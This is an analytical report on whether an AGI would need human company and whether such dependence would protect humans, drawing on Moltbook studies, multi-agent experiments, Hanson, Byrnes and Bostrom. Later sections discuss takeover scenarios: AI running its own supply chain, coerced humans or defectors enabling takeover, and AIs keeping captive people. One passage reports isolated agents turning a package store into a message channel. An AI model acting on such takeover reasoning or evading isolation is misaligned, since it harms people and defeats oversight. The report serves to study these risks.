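Li, Li and Zhou's data also end on 8 February. The next day, Moltbook received 356,389 posts for creating units of a token called mbc-20, which made up 96% of that day's posts. Token posts account for 57% of the whole *MoltNet* collection. An agent that posted them would have strayed from its self-description whether or not anyone had voted for it.

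The flood did provide the best evidence of norms. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the flood hadn't reached, so the agents had evidently noticed what others were doing. But forum users have complained about spam for decades, so a language model could have learned to do this from its training text rather than from other agents.

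### Asking the crowd a question

Records of ordinary activity can't show what a population of agents would do if asked for help. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used undercover agents to post three kinds of task on Moltbook. Its team includes all three researchers who wrote the socialisation study.

| Task | Posts | Posts with replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a very hard exam question | 2,158 | 35 | The discussion reached the right answer 3 times |
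| Solve a simple maths problem using facts spread across several comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Read the last number and continue the count | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

The researchers define collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member could alone. Moltbook fell far short of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that commonly power its agents, scored 15.7% on the exam by itself. Even on the 35 questions that drew replies, the discussions scored 8.6%, while the model alone scored 20%. More than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

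The main problem was that the agents ignored most posts, as people scrolling through a forum probably would too. The maths problems suggest that the agents could combine information from different sources when they tried, but they rarely tried and had no particular reason to. By contrast, the thousand Claude agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem had a common goal and a shared list of tasks. The Superminds Test is therefore good evidence that large numbers of agents don't automatically work together, but much weaker evidence about what the same models could do with a reason to cooperate.

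### Smaller populations with something to coordinate

Agents pay more attention to each other when an experiment rewards them for it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language model agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Both agents scored points if their choices matched. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when agents showed no individual preference for them, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the bias. Lee and colleagues object that the agents were otherwise alike and had no objectives of their own. The experiment shows how a convention can form, but conventions are only one part of a society.

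Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) came closer to a miniature society in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They gave fifty agents different personas, a lasting memory and no task. The agents could post publicly, send private messages or form groups. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. In every run, agents contacted many others at first and then narrowed their attention to a few lasting partners. Their private messaging was highly reciprocal, unlike contact on Moltbook.

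Some pairs of agents formed repeatedly across runs. Pairs that appeared in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. Having similar personalities made little difference. Pairs were somewhat more likely to last if both agents expressed strong and similar emotions when they first met.

The researchers also gave agents the memories of an agent with a very authoritarian persona. This moved their answers on personality tests about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's. So experience can change how an agent behaves if the agent keeps a record of it, although the authoritarian agent's persona had also shaped what it wrote down. The finding that particular pairs recur has held up only for one model with one set of personas.

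In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents, each with its own tasks and deadlines, shared one computer. They bid for time on it with credits and could negotiate in private. Without being told to, agents began to trade favours, form alliances and protect their reputations. One honoured a deal that left it worse off because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment".

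Agents running on the model GLM-5.3 formed alliances and reciprocated only when they could remember earlier rounds and tasks. With that memory, alliances appeared in 27% of negotiation rounds and reciprocity in 18%. Some alliances shut other agents out, and many relationships later gave way to bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the arrangements helped the group as a whole.

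They also describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, although no one had built them a social network. While working on their tasks, the agents invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

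When agents have no task and talk only to each other, their conversations can drift toward spiritual themes. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It describes conversations between two copies of a Claude model that had very open-ended instructions. Nearly all of them turned to consciousness, then typically to gratitude and spiritual unity, and some ended in strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the models to behave this way. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations in which the models had been given a specific task or role.

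This resembles the fixed point that Heylighen expected a closed system to reach. Each copy seems to have reinforced the other's tendencies, with nothing from outside to interrupt them. The result is a limited warning about leaving identical agents alone together, because different personas, memories or tasks might break the pattern. The conversations also don't show that either copy wanted or needed the company.

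### How far these findings apply to an AGI

Moltbook so far looks more like a society than it is, judged by the four conditions that Lee and colleagues propose. It has enough members and some shared rules, but its agents have too little sustained contact and humans steer them too much. The smaller experiments come closer in some respects, since their agents kept agreements and sought out particular partners, but with five or fifty members they are too small.

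An AGI might behave quite differently around other AIs than the agents in these studies do. These agents can write notes to themselves, but their underlying models do not learn from what they read. A system that kept learning would gain more from interacting with other agents. The experiments by Alisch and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues suggest that even a better set of notes makes a large difference. Humans also wrote or chose most of the agents' personas, so the studies provide little evidence about which partners or causes an AI with its own long-term goals would choose.

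Imitation makes the evidence harder to interpret. Language models have learned from huge numbers of forum posts, and Moltbook looks like a forum. Joke religions and angry manifestos are familiar kinds of post, so agents can write them without whatever led people to write the originals. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes agents as drifting from their assigned roles towards the behaviour in their training data, but the study it cites, *MoltNet*, measured only the drift away from the roles. Imitation could also help AIs build a real society, because they would start with human habits such as taking turns and keeping promises.

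The models are also changing quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 powered many of Moltbook's agents in early 2026, and the Claude models in the 2025 conversations are older still. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, agents using Kimi K2.6 formed no alliances, while those using its successor, Kimi K3, released about three months later, formed them in 10% of rounds.

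## Whether an AGI would have social needs, and who could meet them

AI agents that share a computer may trade favours and keep promises only because they want time on it. Such behaviour doesn't show that they need company, which is what the social dependence argument is about. Premise 2, that the interaction must be with humans, holds only if an AGI would need something from other minds that no AI could provide.

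### Three kinds of need

A lighthouse keeper can need other people in three ways. He needs the supply boat's crew to bring him oil and paint, which is an instrumental need because they are a means to keeping the light going. If months alone left him too muddled to keep an accurate log, he would also have a functional need, because he couldn't work properly without company, whatever his goals were. And if he misses his brother, he has a felt need, which means wanting company for its own sake.

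Meeting one of these needs may not help meet the others. A drone could deliver the paint, but he might be just as lonely. A daily radio call from a stranger might keep his mind clear while he still missed his brother.

An AI's need for critics who catch its mistakes, or for news of a changing society, is instrumental. If an AGI needed people only in this way, it would have no reason to keep them once they stopped being useful. A felt need for company seems to support the social dependence argument better, because a more efficient tool couldn't meet a need for friendship.

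### What people need from one another

The psychologists Baumeister and Leary argue in *The Need to Belong* (1995) that people have a pervasive drive to form and keep at least a few lasting, positive relationships. To satisfy it, they need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, in stable relationships where each person cares about the other's welfare. Seeing a constantly changing series of people is less satisfying than seeing the same ones repeatedly, and a bond without contact isn't enough. Chatting with strangers appeals mainly as a possible first step towards a lasting relationship.

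Baumeister and Leary distinguish needs, which damage health, adjustment or well-being when unmet, from wants, which cause passing distress. They count belonging as a need because people without close attachments suffer this kind of damage. They say their hypothesis would be false if many people could live happy, healthy lives in isolation. In this report's terms, belonging is both a felt and a functional need.

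The need to belong has a limit, since people with enough relationships become less driven to form new ones. One relationship can also partly replace another. A new friend can't immediately replace a friend of twenty years, because intimacy and shared experience take time to build, but should do as well in the long run. Baumeister and Leary imagine a young man with no family or close friends who finds enough belonging in a radical political movement.

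The neuroscientist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger or thirst because it signals that something is missing and prompts the sufferer to put it right (Tomova, Tye and Saxe, 2021, *The neuroscience of unmet social needs*). Other animals seem to have a similar signal. Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction* describes a mouse reunited with her sister after five days alone in a cage. She squeaks at her sister, follows her around and crawls underneath her.

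Baumeister and Leary think this drive evolved because groups shared food, helped raise one another's young and defended themselves together. Children who stayed close to adults were more likely to survive. Software doesn't need food or parental care, so most of these pressures wouldn't apply to it. Competition for resources might, because a lone individual is at a severe disadvantage against a group. An AI among rival AIs could therefore have good reason to seek allies, but this need would be instrumental and wouldn't make it lonely.

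### Four designs for an AGI

An AGI with a single goal, such as producing as many batteries as possible, would value company only if it helped produce batteries. It might need suppliers, and critics to find faults in its plans. A felt need for company would be a handicap. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise an argument that an AGI wishing to act efficiently would modify itself to behave more like the rational agent of economic theory. If the battery-making AGI enjoyed conversation for its own sake, and conversation reduced production, it would have a reason to remove the enjoyment.

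A language model is harder to assess. It can write convincingly about loneliness because it has learned from many descriptions of people missing one another. But an ordinary chatbot does no computing between messages, so it has no time alone in which a need for company could build up, as hunger does between meals. An agent that ran continuously and remembered its past might be different, particularly if it kept learning. Training may also have given a language model a character that seeks company, whether or not it feels anything.

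The third design is an AGI with social instincts. Sotala and Yampolskiy rate human-like architectures among the most promising long-term approaches to safety. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes one in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. In his version, engineers would work out which innate drives underlie human social and moral feelings, improve them if possible, and build them into an AGI that learns much as a brain does.

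Byrnes concentrates on two human drives, which he describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The drive for compassion amounts to wanting another person to feel pleasure, and the drive to feel liked or admired amounts to wanting that person to feel pleasure when they think about you. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 essay, Byrnes calls the corresponding signals in an AGI "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward". He would not give an AGI the hostile counterparts of these drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

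Compassion alone doesn't create a need for company. Someone can be glad that an old friend is thriving without wanting to see her. The desire for approval comes closer, since someone has to give the approval, but that person may be imaginary. Byrnes points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character.

He is unsure whether an imagined audience would be enough, and presents both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people's behavior deteriorates without social contact, so pride in behaving well must depend, at least occasionally, on real approval and a real chance of getting caught. The optimist replies that engineers might find out why humans need this and adjust the AGI so that it doesn't. If the pessimist is right, such an AGI would have a functional need for company to stay decent, even if it could do physics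 well alone.

The last design is an emulated human brain, a computer model of one person's brain that is accurate enough to think and behave as that person would. It would inherit that person's need to belong. Leaving it alone for years would probably harm it in the same way solitary confinement harms a prisoner.

| Design | Instrumental need | Functional need | Felt need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed optimiser | Yes, while others have something useful | Perhaps for critics | Unlikely, and it would have reason to remove one |
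| Language model | Depends on its task | Perhaps for current information | Unknown |
| AGI with social instincts | Yes | Perhaps, to keep behaving well | Likely if the design works, at least in its behaviour |
| Emulated human brain | Yes | Probably | Yes, if emulations feel anything |

### What current models' preferences can show

Existing models express preferences. According to *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Claude's concern for animals is so strong that researchers testing whether it would refuse a task asked it to help a factory farming company. The essay suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and that the model filled in the rest of the character from stereotypes about such people.

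A liking for company could arise in the same way, because warm, curious characters in novels usually enjoy talking. This is also a reason not to read much into the conversations in which two copies of Claude gradually began declaring their spiritual unity.

Experiments can still show whether a model's preference for company stays the same when the question is reworded, and whether the model will give up something else to satisfy it. A preference that passed both tests would help predict what the model will do, but it wouldn't show whether the model felt anything. The isolated mouse's behaviour is better evidence of feeling in this respect because, unlike the model, she wasn't trained on descriptions of loneliness.

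A stricter test, based on Baumeister and Leary's criteria, would give two copies of an agent the same work and the same information for a month. One copy would have companions who talked to it only about things unrelated to the work, and the other would have no company. If the isolated copy's work deteriorated, or if it later paid for conversation until it had had enough, that would be good evidence of something that works like a social need. The agent might still be imitating lonely people, but the practical effect on anyone working with it would be similar. Even a clear result would apply only to that model, because an AGI with a different reward function could want quite different things.

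### Who would count as company

An instrumental need can be met in more ways than any other kind, because any mind that can do the job will meet it, and often a tool will too. If an AGI needs a bridge inspected, it has no reason to care whether a person, another AI or a camera does the inspection.

A functional need is harder to meet. Useful criticism has to come from a mind with different blind spots, though a differently trained AI might provide it. News about human society has to come from humans, but they don't have to be the AGI's friends or even know that they are supplying it.

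If an AGI felt a need for company, whether other AIs could satisfy it would depend on what triggered the need and what relieved it. If the need resembled the human need to belong, the AGI would want partners who interacted with it often, stayed in its life and cared how it was doing. Other AIs could easily meet the first two conditions. Whether they could care is uncertain, but if an AGI could form a real bond with humans, then at least one AI would be able to care about somebody.

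Humans might also be frustratingly slow for an AGI, which would find frequent contact much easier with minds that run at its own speed. Byrnes estimates that computer chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at parallel processing, a brain-like AGI could run at 1,000 times human speed. If a person took a minute to answer, the wait would then seem like nearly 17 hours to the AGI. It could slow itself down to talk, but its other friends and projects would get far ahead in the meantime.

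A similar AI would therefore make a convenient companion for the AGI and a different AI a more useful critic, so neither role requires a human. Premise 2 requires the AGI to feel a desire for human company in particular, and being sociable would not by itself produce that desire.

### Hanson's society of emulated minds

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the fullest account of minds that live mainly among their own kind. Hanson assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", become cheap to make before other kinds of AI reach human level, and he uses standard economics and social science to work out what their world would be like. In that world, an employer can train one em and copy it a million times. Most ems run at about 1,000 times human speed, live in virtual reality, earn little more than the cost of their hardware and work nearly all the time.

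In Hanson's scenario, ems have plenty of company. Where many copies of the same team do the same kind of work, each team's members are created together, retire together and almost never split up. They socialise mostly within the team. This fits Baumeister and Leary's account well, because the members have frequent contact within a bond that lasts as long as they do. Hanson expects romance to continue too, although ems don't need sex to reproduce.

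Biological humans live comfortably at the edge of this world, and ems feel gratitude but not respect towards them. So the machines whose need for company is most like a human's meet it almost entirely without the humans they came from. This is a problem for premise 2, even in the design that seemed to suit it best.

A defender of premise 2 could answer that ems are human in every way that matters, and so do have human company. The premise would then be true, but only because "human" included emulations, and it would no longer give biological people any special importance.

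The forecast in Hanson's book assumes, among other things, competitive markets with little regulation. A critique in Econlib (2016) points out that many of the book's arguments work by analogy, reasoning that ems are copies of humans and so will typically do what humans typically do in the same situation. This is a reasonable way to infer that ems would want friends, but it doesn't work for an AI with a different sort of mind. Hanson also expected other AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, and the progress of language models has made that order of events much less likely.

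### Whether a copy is company

Hanson calls all the ems copied from one person a "clan". According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, most of an em's companions will be near-copies of itself or copies from other well-established clans. In Hanson's own summary, near-copies have a smaller place in everyday social life. Ems trust their clans more than people trust their families, and clans handle money, legal liability and politics. Ems also travel to visit other copies of themselves. But each social setting usually has only one em from each clan, because more would complicate relationships, and clans bond better if their members avoid meeting directly.

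A new copy of you would have no news to tell you and would already know all your jokes. It would also want the same things you do, including your job and your spouse, which is a good reason to keep it at a distance. It would become better company as its life diverged from yours. After ten years apart, it would have ten years of stories to tell you and would be more like a twin who had moved abroad.

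Nothing in Baumeister and Leary's account requires friends to be different from each other. Two copies of an AGI could meet its conditions for belonging by seeing each other often and caring about each other for decades. But they would be much less help than different minds in spotting each other's mistakes. A copy can therefore satisfy the felt need to belong but not the functional need for criticism.

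In the thought experiment *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson considers copying people along with their friends. He asks readers to picture living in a close-knit community of fifty to a few hundred people who work together and find most of their friends and lovers within it. In the scenario, somebody made a hundred exact copies of the whole community five years ago and spread them around the world. Hanson asks how it would feel to live in one.

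Suppose a fire destroyed your community while you were away. You could travel to another copy of it and find your best friend there, with every memory of you up to five years ago. Baumeister and Leary see the time it takes to build intimacy as the main obstacle to replacing a friend, and here most of that time has already passed. A new difficulty is that this friend already has a version of you.

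AIs could avoid even the loss of companions by keeping backups. Hanson calculates that ems could afford to back themselves up at least every five minutes of their own time, so a restored friend might be missing only the last few minutes of memories. An AI society with such backups would have less need for outsiders to replace lost companions than any human society has had.

### Simulated people

An AGI that wanted human company in particular could try to simulate it. Chalmers suggests that designers might simulate a cultural environment for an AI, and the same approach would work for an AI building one for itself.

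A simulated companion that took little compute to run would say friendly things but have no mind. People become fond of fictional characters, so such a companion might satisfy a want that responds only to faces and voices. It wouldn't satisfy a want for somebody who really cares, at least while the AGI knew that the companion had no mind.

A simulation detailed enough to care would be another mind, and would cost about as much to run. Hanson expects intelligent background characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds, but his ems are poor, and a superintelligence that controlled an economy might find the cost negligible. He also imagines "open-source lovers", ems that anybody may copy as a romantic partner, which would guarantee every em a reasonably good relationship.

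A simulated person with human feelings could suffer, and would be at the mercy of whoever ran the simulation. That is a serious moral objection to creating one, but it wouldn't stop an AGI that didn't share it. The AGI would need enough information about real people to make simulated ones, but it wouldn't need the real people to stay alive and free.

### Removing the want

Matthews (2019) describes loneliness as a response to a gap between the social contact an individual expects and the contact it gets. In a much simplified form,

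felt lack = expected contact − actual contact

whenever the result is above zero. People usually reduce the lack by finding company, because they have little control over the level they expect. An AI with access to its own code might be able to lower that level instead. If it expected no contact, solitude would leave it lacking nothing.

Byrnes thinks such changes are possible for at least some social drives. He believes separate circuits in the brain produce compassion and the enjoyment of other people's misfortunes, so engineers could turn one up and the other down. He warns this might have side effects, and that other drives may be impossible to separate. Hanson expects ems to be harder to edit, because nobody will understand an emulated brain well enough to reorganise it. He thinks ems' interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken, but he expects the features that support social interaction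 to be among the last to disappear.

An AGI that could remove its desire for company might choose to keep it. Most parents would turn down a pill that stopped them from missing their children, because the pill would also end something they value. An AGI that loved its friends could reason the same way, but this reason wouldn't apply to one that merely found loneliness a nuisance.

Someone other than the AI might also decide whether it has social needs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) observes that a computer in power, unlike a human king, could reprogram its servants to want to obey. Similarly, an owner could remove an AI's wish for friends because it distracted the AI from work.

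Editing itself could rid an AI of the feelings that accompany its social needs, but not of the needs. An AI that no longer wanted critics would still make the mistakes they used to catch, just as a person who no longer felt hungry would still starve without food.

### Competition without friendship

Competition between AIs might eliminate friendship even if no individual AI chose to give it up. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) worries that unchecked evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. Friendship, play, love and humour may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help a digital worker compete.

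Small differences would be enough. Imagine two kinds of AI that start out equally numerous and spend everything they earn on making more copies. One never stops working and grows by 10% a month. The other spends a tenth of its time with friends and grows by 9%. After n months, the ratio between them is

(1.10 / 1.09)ⁿ

The AIs without friends outnumber the others by 3 to 1 after ten years and by about 240 to 1 after fifty, even though none of them has attacked anybody or decided that friendship is worthless.

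*Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) discusses the version of this worry in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where billions or trillions of digital minds compete for a bare living. Bostrom compares the worst outcome to a Disneyland without children, full of marvels that nobody is there to enjoy. Hanson describes a similar world more cheerfully. His ems are poor and overworked, but most are glad to exist, and they still have friends.

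The arithmetic assumes that time with friends produces nothing. Among humans it often produces trust, which makes deals cheaper and teams steadier. Hanson's ems socialise within teams that work well together, and competition would favour friendships of that sort. Friendships that bring no advantage would be the least likely to survive, and these could easily include one between a very fast AI and a slow human with nothing to trade. Byrnes expects similar pressure on AGIs with social instincts, so that ruthlessly selfish versions tend to replace joyous and generous ones.

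Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits benefit future minds. Center on Long-Term Risk notes that competition could also end if one faction took over or if the competitors reached a stable agreement. Social wants might then survive, depending on what the winner or the parties to the agreement valued.

### Building an AI that cares about humans

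An AGI might still care about humans specifically. Byrnes writes in a 2026 essay that human social instincts depend partly on innate detectors for things like faces, speech and the way people walk. Engineers could use ordinary machine learning to give an AGI detectors for the same signals. Byrnes leans towards tuning these detectors to people alone, and expects animals to benefit because people want animals treated well. Programmers could also choose whose approval the AGI cared about.

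If the detectors missed people, the AGI might be as indifferent to us as most of us are to bacteria. If they were triggered too easily, it might devote resources to the happiness of teddy bears. And if they responded to minds that resembled its own, other AIs would trigger them more reliably than humans would.

Kind treatment during training wouldn't be enough to produce this care, because the AGI would already need the right instincts. Byrnes compares raising an AGI in a loving family to raising a wolf or a chimpanzee in one, where sometimes someone loses a limb. A family upbringing would also be slow, since an AGI running at 1,000 times human speed could otherwise get through twenty years of experience in about a week. Byrnes suggests that it might learn mostly from videos instead, so even an AGI designed to care about people might spend very little of its upbringing with them.

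Whether such an AGI would need humans depends on what would satisfy it. A few friends may be enough to meet a need for company, and a good simulation or a change to the AGI's own code might remove the need. Caring about people's welfare is a value, and it isn't satisfied in the same way. A mother who wants her grown-up son to be happy isn't satisfied by a convincing actor who plays him, or by a pill that stops her worrying. She may want him to be happy even if she will never see him again.

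Sympathy Reward is meant to produce something closer to a value, while Approval Reward could produce something closer to a need. Values can also go wrong, and Byrnes warns that an AGI driven by sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and keep them blissful on heroin. But if engineers gave an AGI a sound concern for people, it would have a reason to protect them even if it preferred the company of other AIs and never felt lonely.

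## Whether needing humans would protect them

Premise 3 of the social dependence argument is that an AI that needs interaction with humans cannot or will not dominate them. An AI might want company and teaching from people, and it might also need them to maintain its hardware, supply insights that machines lack, rebuild after a disaster, serve as objects of study, or trade with it.

An AI's need for humans would protect humanity in general only if the need lasted, meeting it took a large number of free people, and no easier substitute would work.

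| Possible need | How long it would last | Who could meet it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and reproduction | Until machines can run their own supply chain | Tens of millions of people today, fewer later, free or not | Robots |
| Mathematical insight | Probably not a real need | A few mathematicians, free or not | Other AI systems |
| Backup after a disaster | As long as disasters are possible | One fairly independent colony | Distant copies of the AI |
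| Study | Until there is little left to learn | A sample of people, free or not | Records, simulations, other AIs |
| Trade | While human work is worth more than its upkeep | Anyone whose work is worth paying for | Cheaper machines |

For its need for humans to protect them, an AI would also have to recognise that need and act on it. Fishing communities in Newfoundland depended on cod for centuries, but overfishing still destroyed the stock, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. No skipper wanted the stock to collapse, but each gained by catching more before the others did. Rival AIs could use people up in the same way, even if all of them would be worse off afterwards.

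### Machines that cannot reproduce

In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Samuel Butler imagined machines that would need people to feed them, repair them and help them give birth. He reasoned that the machines would treat people kindly for the same reason that people treat their horses and dogs kindly. If humanity died out, he thought, machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Britain would be if they lost all their animals and all foreign trade.

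Butler did not find this reassuring, because he thought the machines would depend on people only until they developed reproductive organs of their own, and that people would be eager to help them do it. In the meantime, he thought, people would live like domestic animals under the machines' rule, perhaps happier than before. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Two years later, Butler tried out the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs of the human body, and called it a mistake to expect them to triumph over mankind. If a person and a machine are one organism, it makes little sense to ask whether one will dominate the other. This view fits his examples of an umbrella and a pair of spectacles better than it fits an AI with goals of its own.

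### When AI could run its own supply chain

The modern equivalent of Butler's reproductive organs is the chain of mines, factories and power stations that produces computer chips and keeps them running. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Its robots would have to repair power lines and buildings to keep the AIs running. To grow, the population would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations.

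The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects this to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

They disagree largely about robots. Lee argues that no robot has anything like the human hand. He also argues that a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't economical, whereas a human body can work for decades. And he doubts that AIs would have all the knowledge they needed. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks. Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. She also expects companies to train AI on the unwritten skills of chipmaking,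 because automating that work would be so profitable.

Other forecasts use a milestone called parity. A field reaches parity when losing all its human workers would damage it less than going back to the AI of 2020. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a median of late 2034 for parity both in winning wars and in maintaining and improving the whole AI supply chain. It reports Cotra's median for parity in AI production as mid-2032.

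Lee's doubts are about hardware, so rapid progress in software does not answer them. But even on his median estimate, the machines' need for human labour would end within the lifetimes of many people alive today.

An AI might not have to wait that long. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track that number. She also asks about an intermediate stage, in which an AI supplies all the expertise and directs unskilled people through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He expects it to take far more than a few thousand people, because if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be there. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of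 coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for an AI takeover.

### The last 1% of the work

How much leverage people have depends partly on how much of a project still needs them. Suppose that humans alone would take a time T to finish a project, that a fraction h of the work still needs humans, and that AI does the rest in almost no time. Then

duration = h × T

If T is 100 months, reducing the share of work that needs people from 50% to 1% cuts the project from 50 months to one, making it 50 times faster.

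Sotala and Yampolskiy write that the same change could make AI development 99 times faster, and compare the relationship to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computation gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI does its share k times as fast as people would, the law gives a speed, relative to an all-human project, of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

When k is enormous, the speedup is 2 for a project that is half human and 100 for one that is 1% human, so the second is only 50 times as fast as the first. The figure of 99 may come from comparing the 1% project with an all-human one. The gain is much smaller if AI is only moderately fast. With k = 10, cutting the human share from 50% to 1% makes the project about five times as fast.

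The people who do the last 1% of the work could have a lot of power, since nothing gets finished without them. But replacing them becomes more valuable as their share shrinks. Cutting the human share from 50% to 49% saves 2% of the time, while cutting it from 2% to 1% saves half. A few specialists are also easier to bribe, threaten or replace with a retrained machine than millions of workers are. And they could use their leverage to get a good deal only for themselves.

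### Insight, insurance and study

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that, for any given machine, a person can recognise at least one truth that the machine can't prove. For any consistent formal system F that includes enough arithmetic, there is a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". F can't prove G, which makes G true, and Lucas held that a person can see that it is true.

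Hilary Putnam had already published the standard objection. A person can show only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To show that G itself is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent, which may be impossible when F is as complicated as an advanced AI.

Lucas was writing about whether minds are machines, and even if his argument were sound, it would give an AI little reason to keep people around. Few practical projects, such as building power stations, depend on a Gödel sentence, and an AI that needed help with one could hold a few mathematicians captive. The broader idea that machines lack mathematical insight is also hard to maintain now that Claude has found the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM conjecture.

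Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of the singularity, suggested to an interviewer that machines might keep humans as a backup. If all the machines disappeared, people would eventually create another singularity, because it is in their nature. The idea is sensible because people and computers are vulnerable to different things. A computer virus that disabled every machine on Earth would leave people alive. Humans would also need some freedom to serve as a backup, because captives who had never built anything would be slow to rebuild a civilisation.

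But one colony of humans might be enough, so an AI's need for humans might not protect anyone outside it. An AI could also store copies of itself underground or on the Moon, and these could restart far sooner than humans could reinvent computing. The copies would share its goals, whereas people starting again might build an AI with quite different goals.

An AI might also study humans, perhaps to predict what alien civilisations are like. Humans would be an important clue because they are the only species known to have built AI. But the AI could learn much of this from records, simulations and other AIs, and it would probably learn less from each further generation of people. Being studied also doesn't imply being treated well. Biologists leave animals alone when they want to see natural behaviour, but may infect them to understand a disease.

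Similar limits apply to the needs discussed earlier. An AGI that felt a need for human friends might be satisfied with a few, and one that relied on human data and judgement might stop needing more once it had learned enough.

### Trade and the fate of the working horse

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a more general reason to think people would remain useful. Even if an AI is better than people at everything, both sides can gain if people do the work where they are least far behind.

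The essay *learning more from horse employment history* illustrates the principle with a horse and a tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). The tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. A farmer with three acres to plough should therefore have the horse plough one, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

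Now suppose hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, so the horse's work is worth $1 a day to the farmer. If the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer loses 50 cents a day, even though the division of labour is efficient.

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on human wages wherever an AI can do the same job equally well:

highest hourly wage = cost of an hour of AI time × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour)

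A person would choose the task where employers would pay the most for their work. If AI is 20 times as productive as the person even at that task, and an hour of AI time costs $4, nobody will pay the person more than 20 cents an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that this maximum wage is above zero, but not that it will buy enough food.

The result depends heavily on the cost of AI time. If chips were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $4,000, the ceiling on wages would be $200 an hour and people could live very well. The optimistic case for wages therefore depends on chips, electricity and robots staying scarce, which is less likely if AIs can produce more of all three.

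AI could also make food and housing cheaper, so that people could live on less. Horses similarly became cheaper to feed when the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, yet American farmers kept replacing them with tractors. One possible explanation, raised in the discussion of the essay, is that hay was only part of the expense, and tractors did little to lower the cost of stables, vets and the farmer's time. AI might reduce human living costs more broadly. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that an AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials.

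Britain's working horses show how quickly such a change can happen. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. Clark observes that there was always a wage low enough to keep them all in work, but it would not have paid for their feed, let alone for breeding replacements.

Before the internal combustion engine, predictions that machines would replace horses had repeatedly been wrong. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one in about three years. But trains brought passengers and goods that needed carrying to and from stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly everything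 a horse did. The long history of machines creating new jobs for people is therefore weak evidence about an AI that could do those new jobs too.

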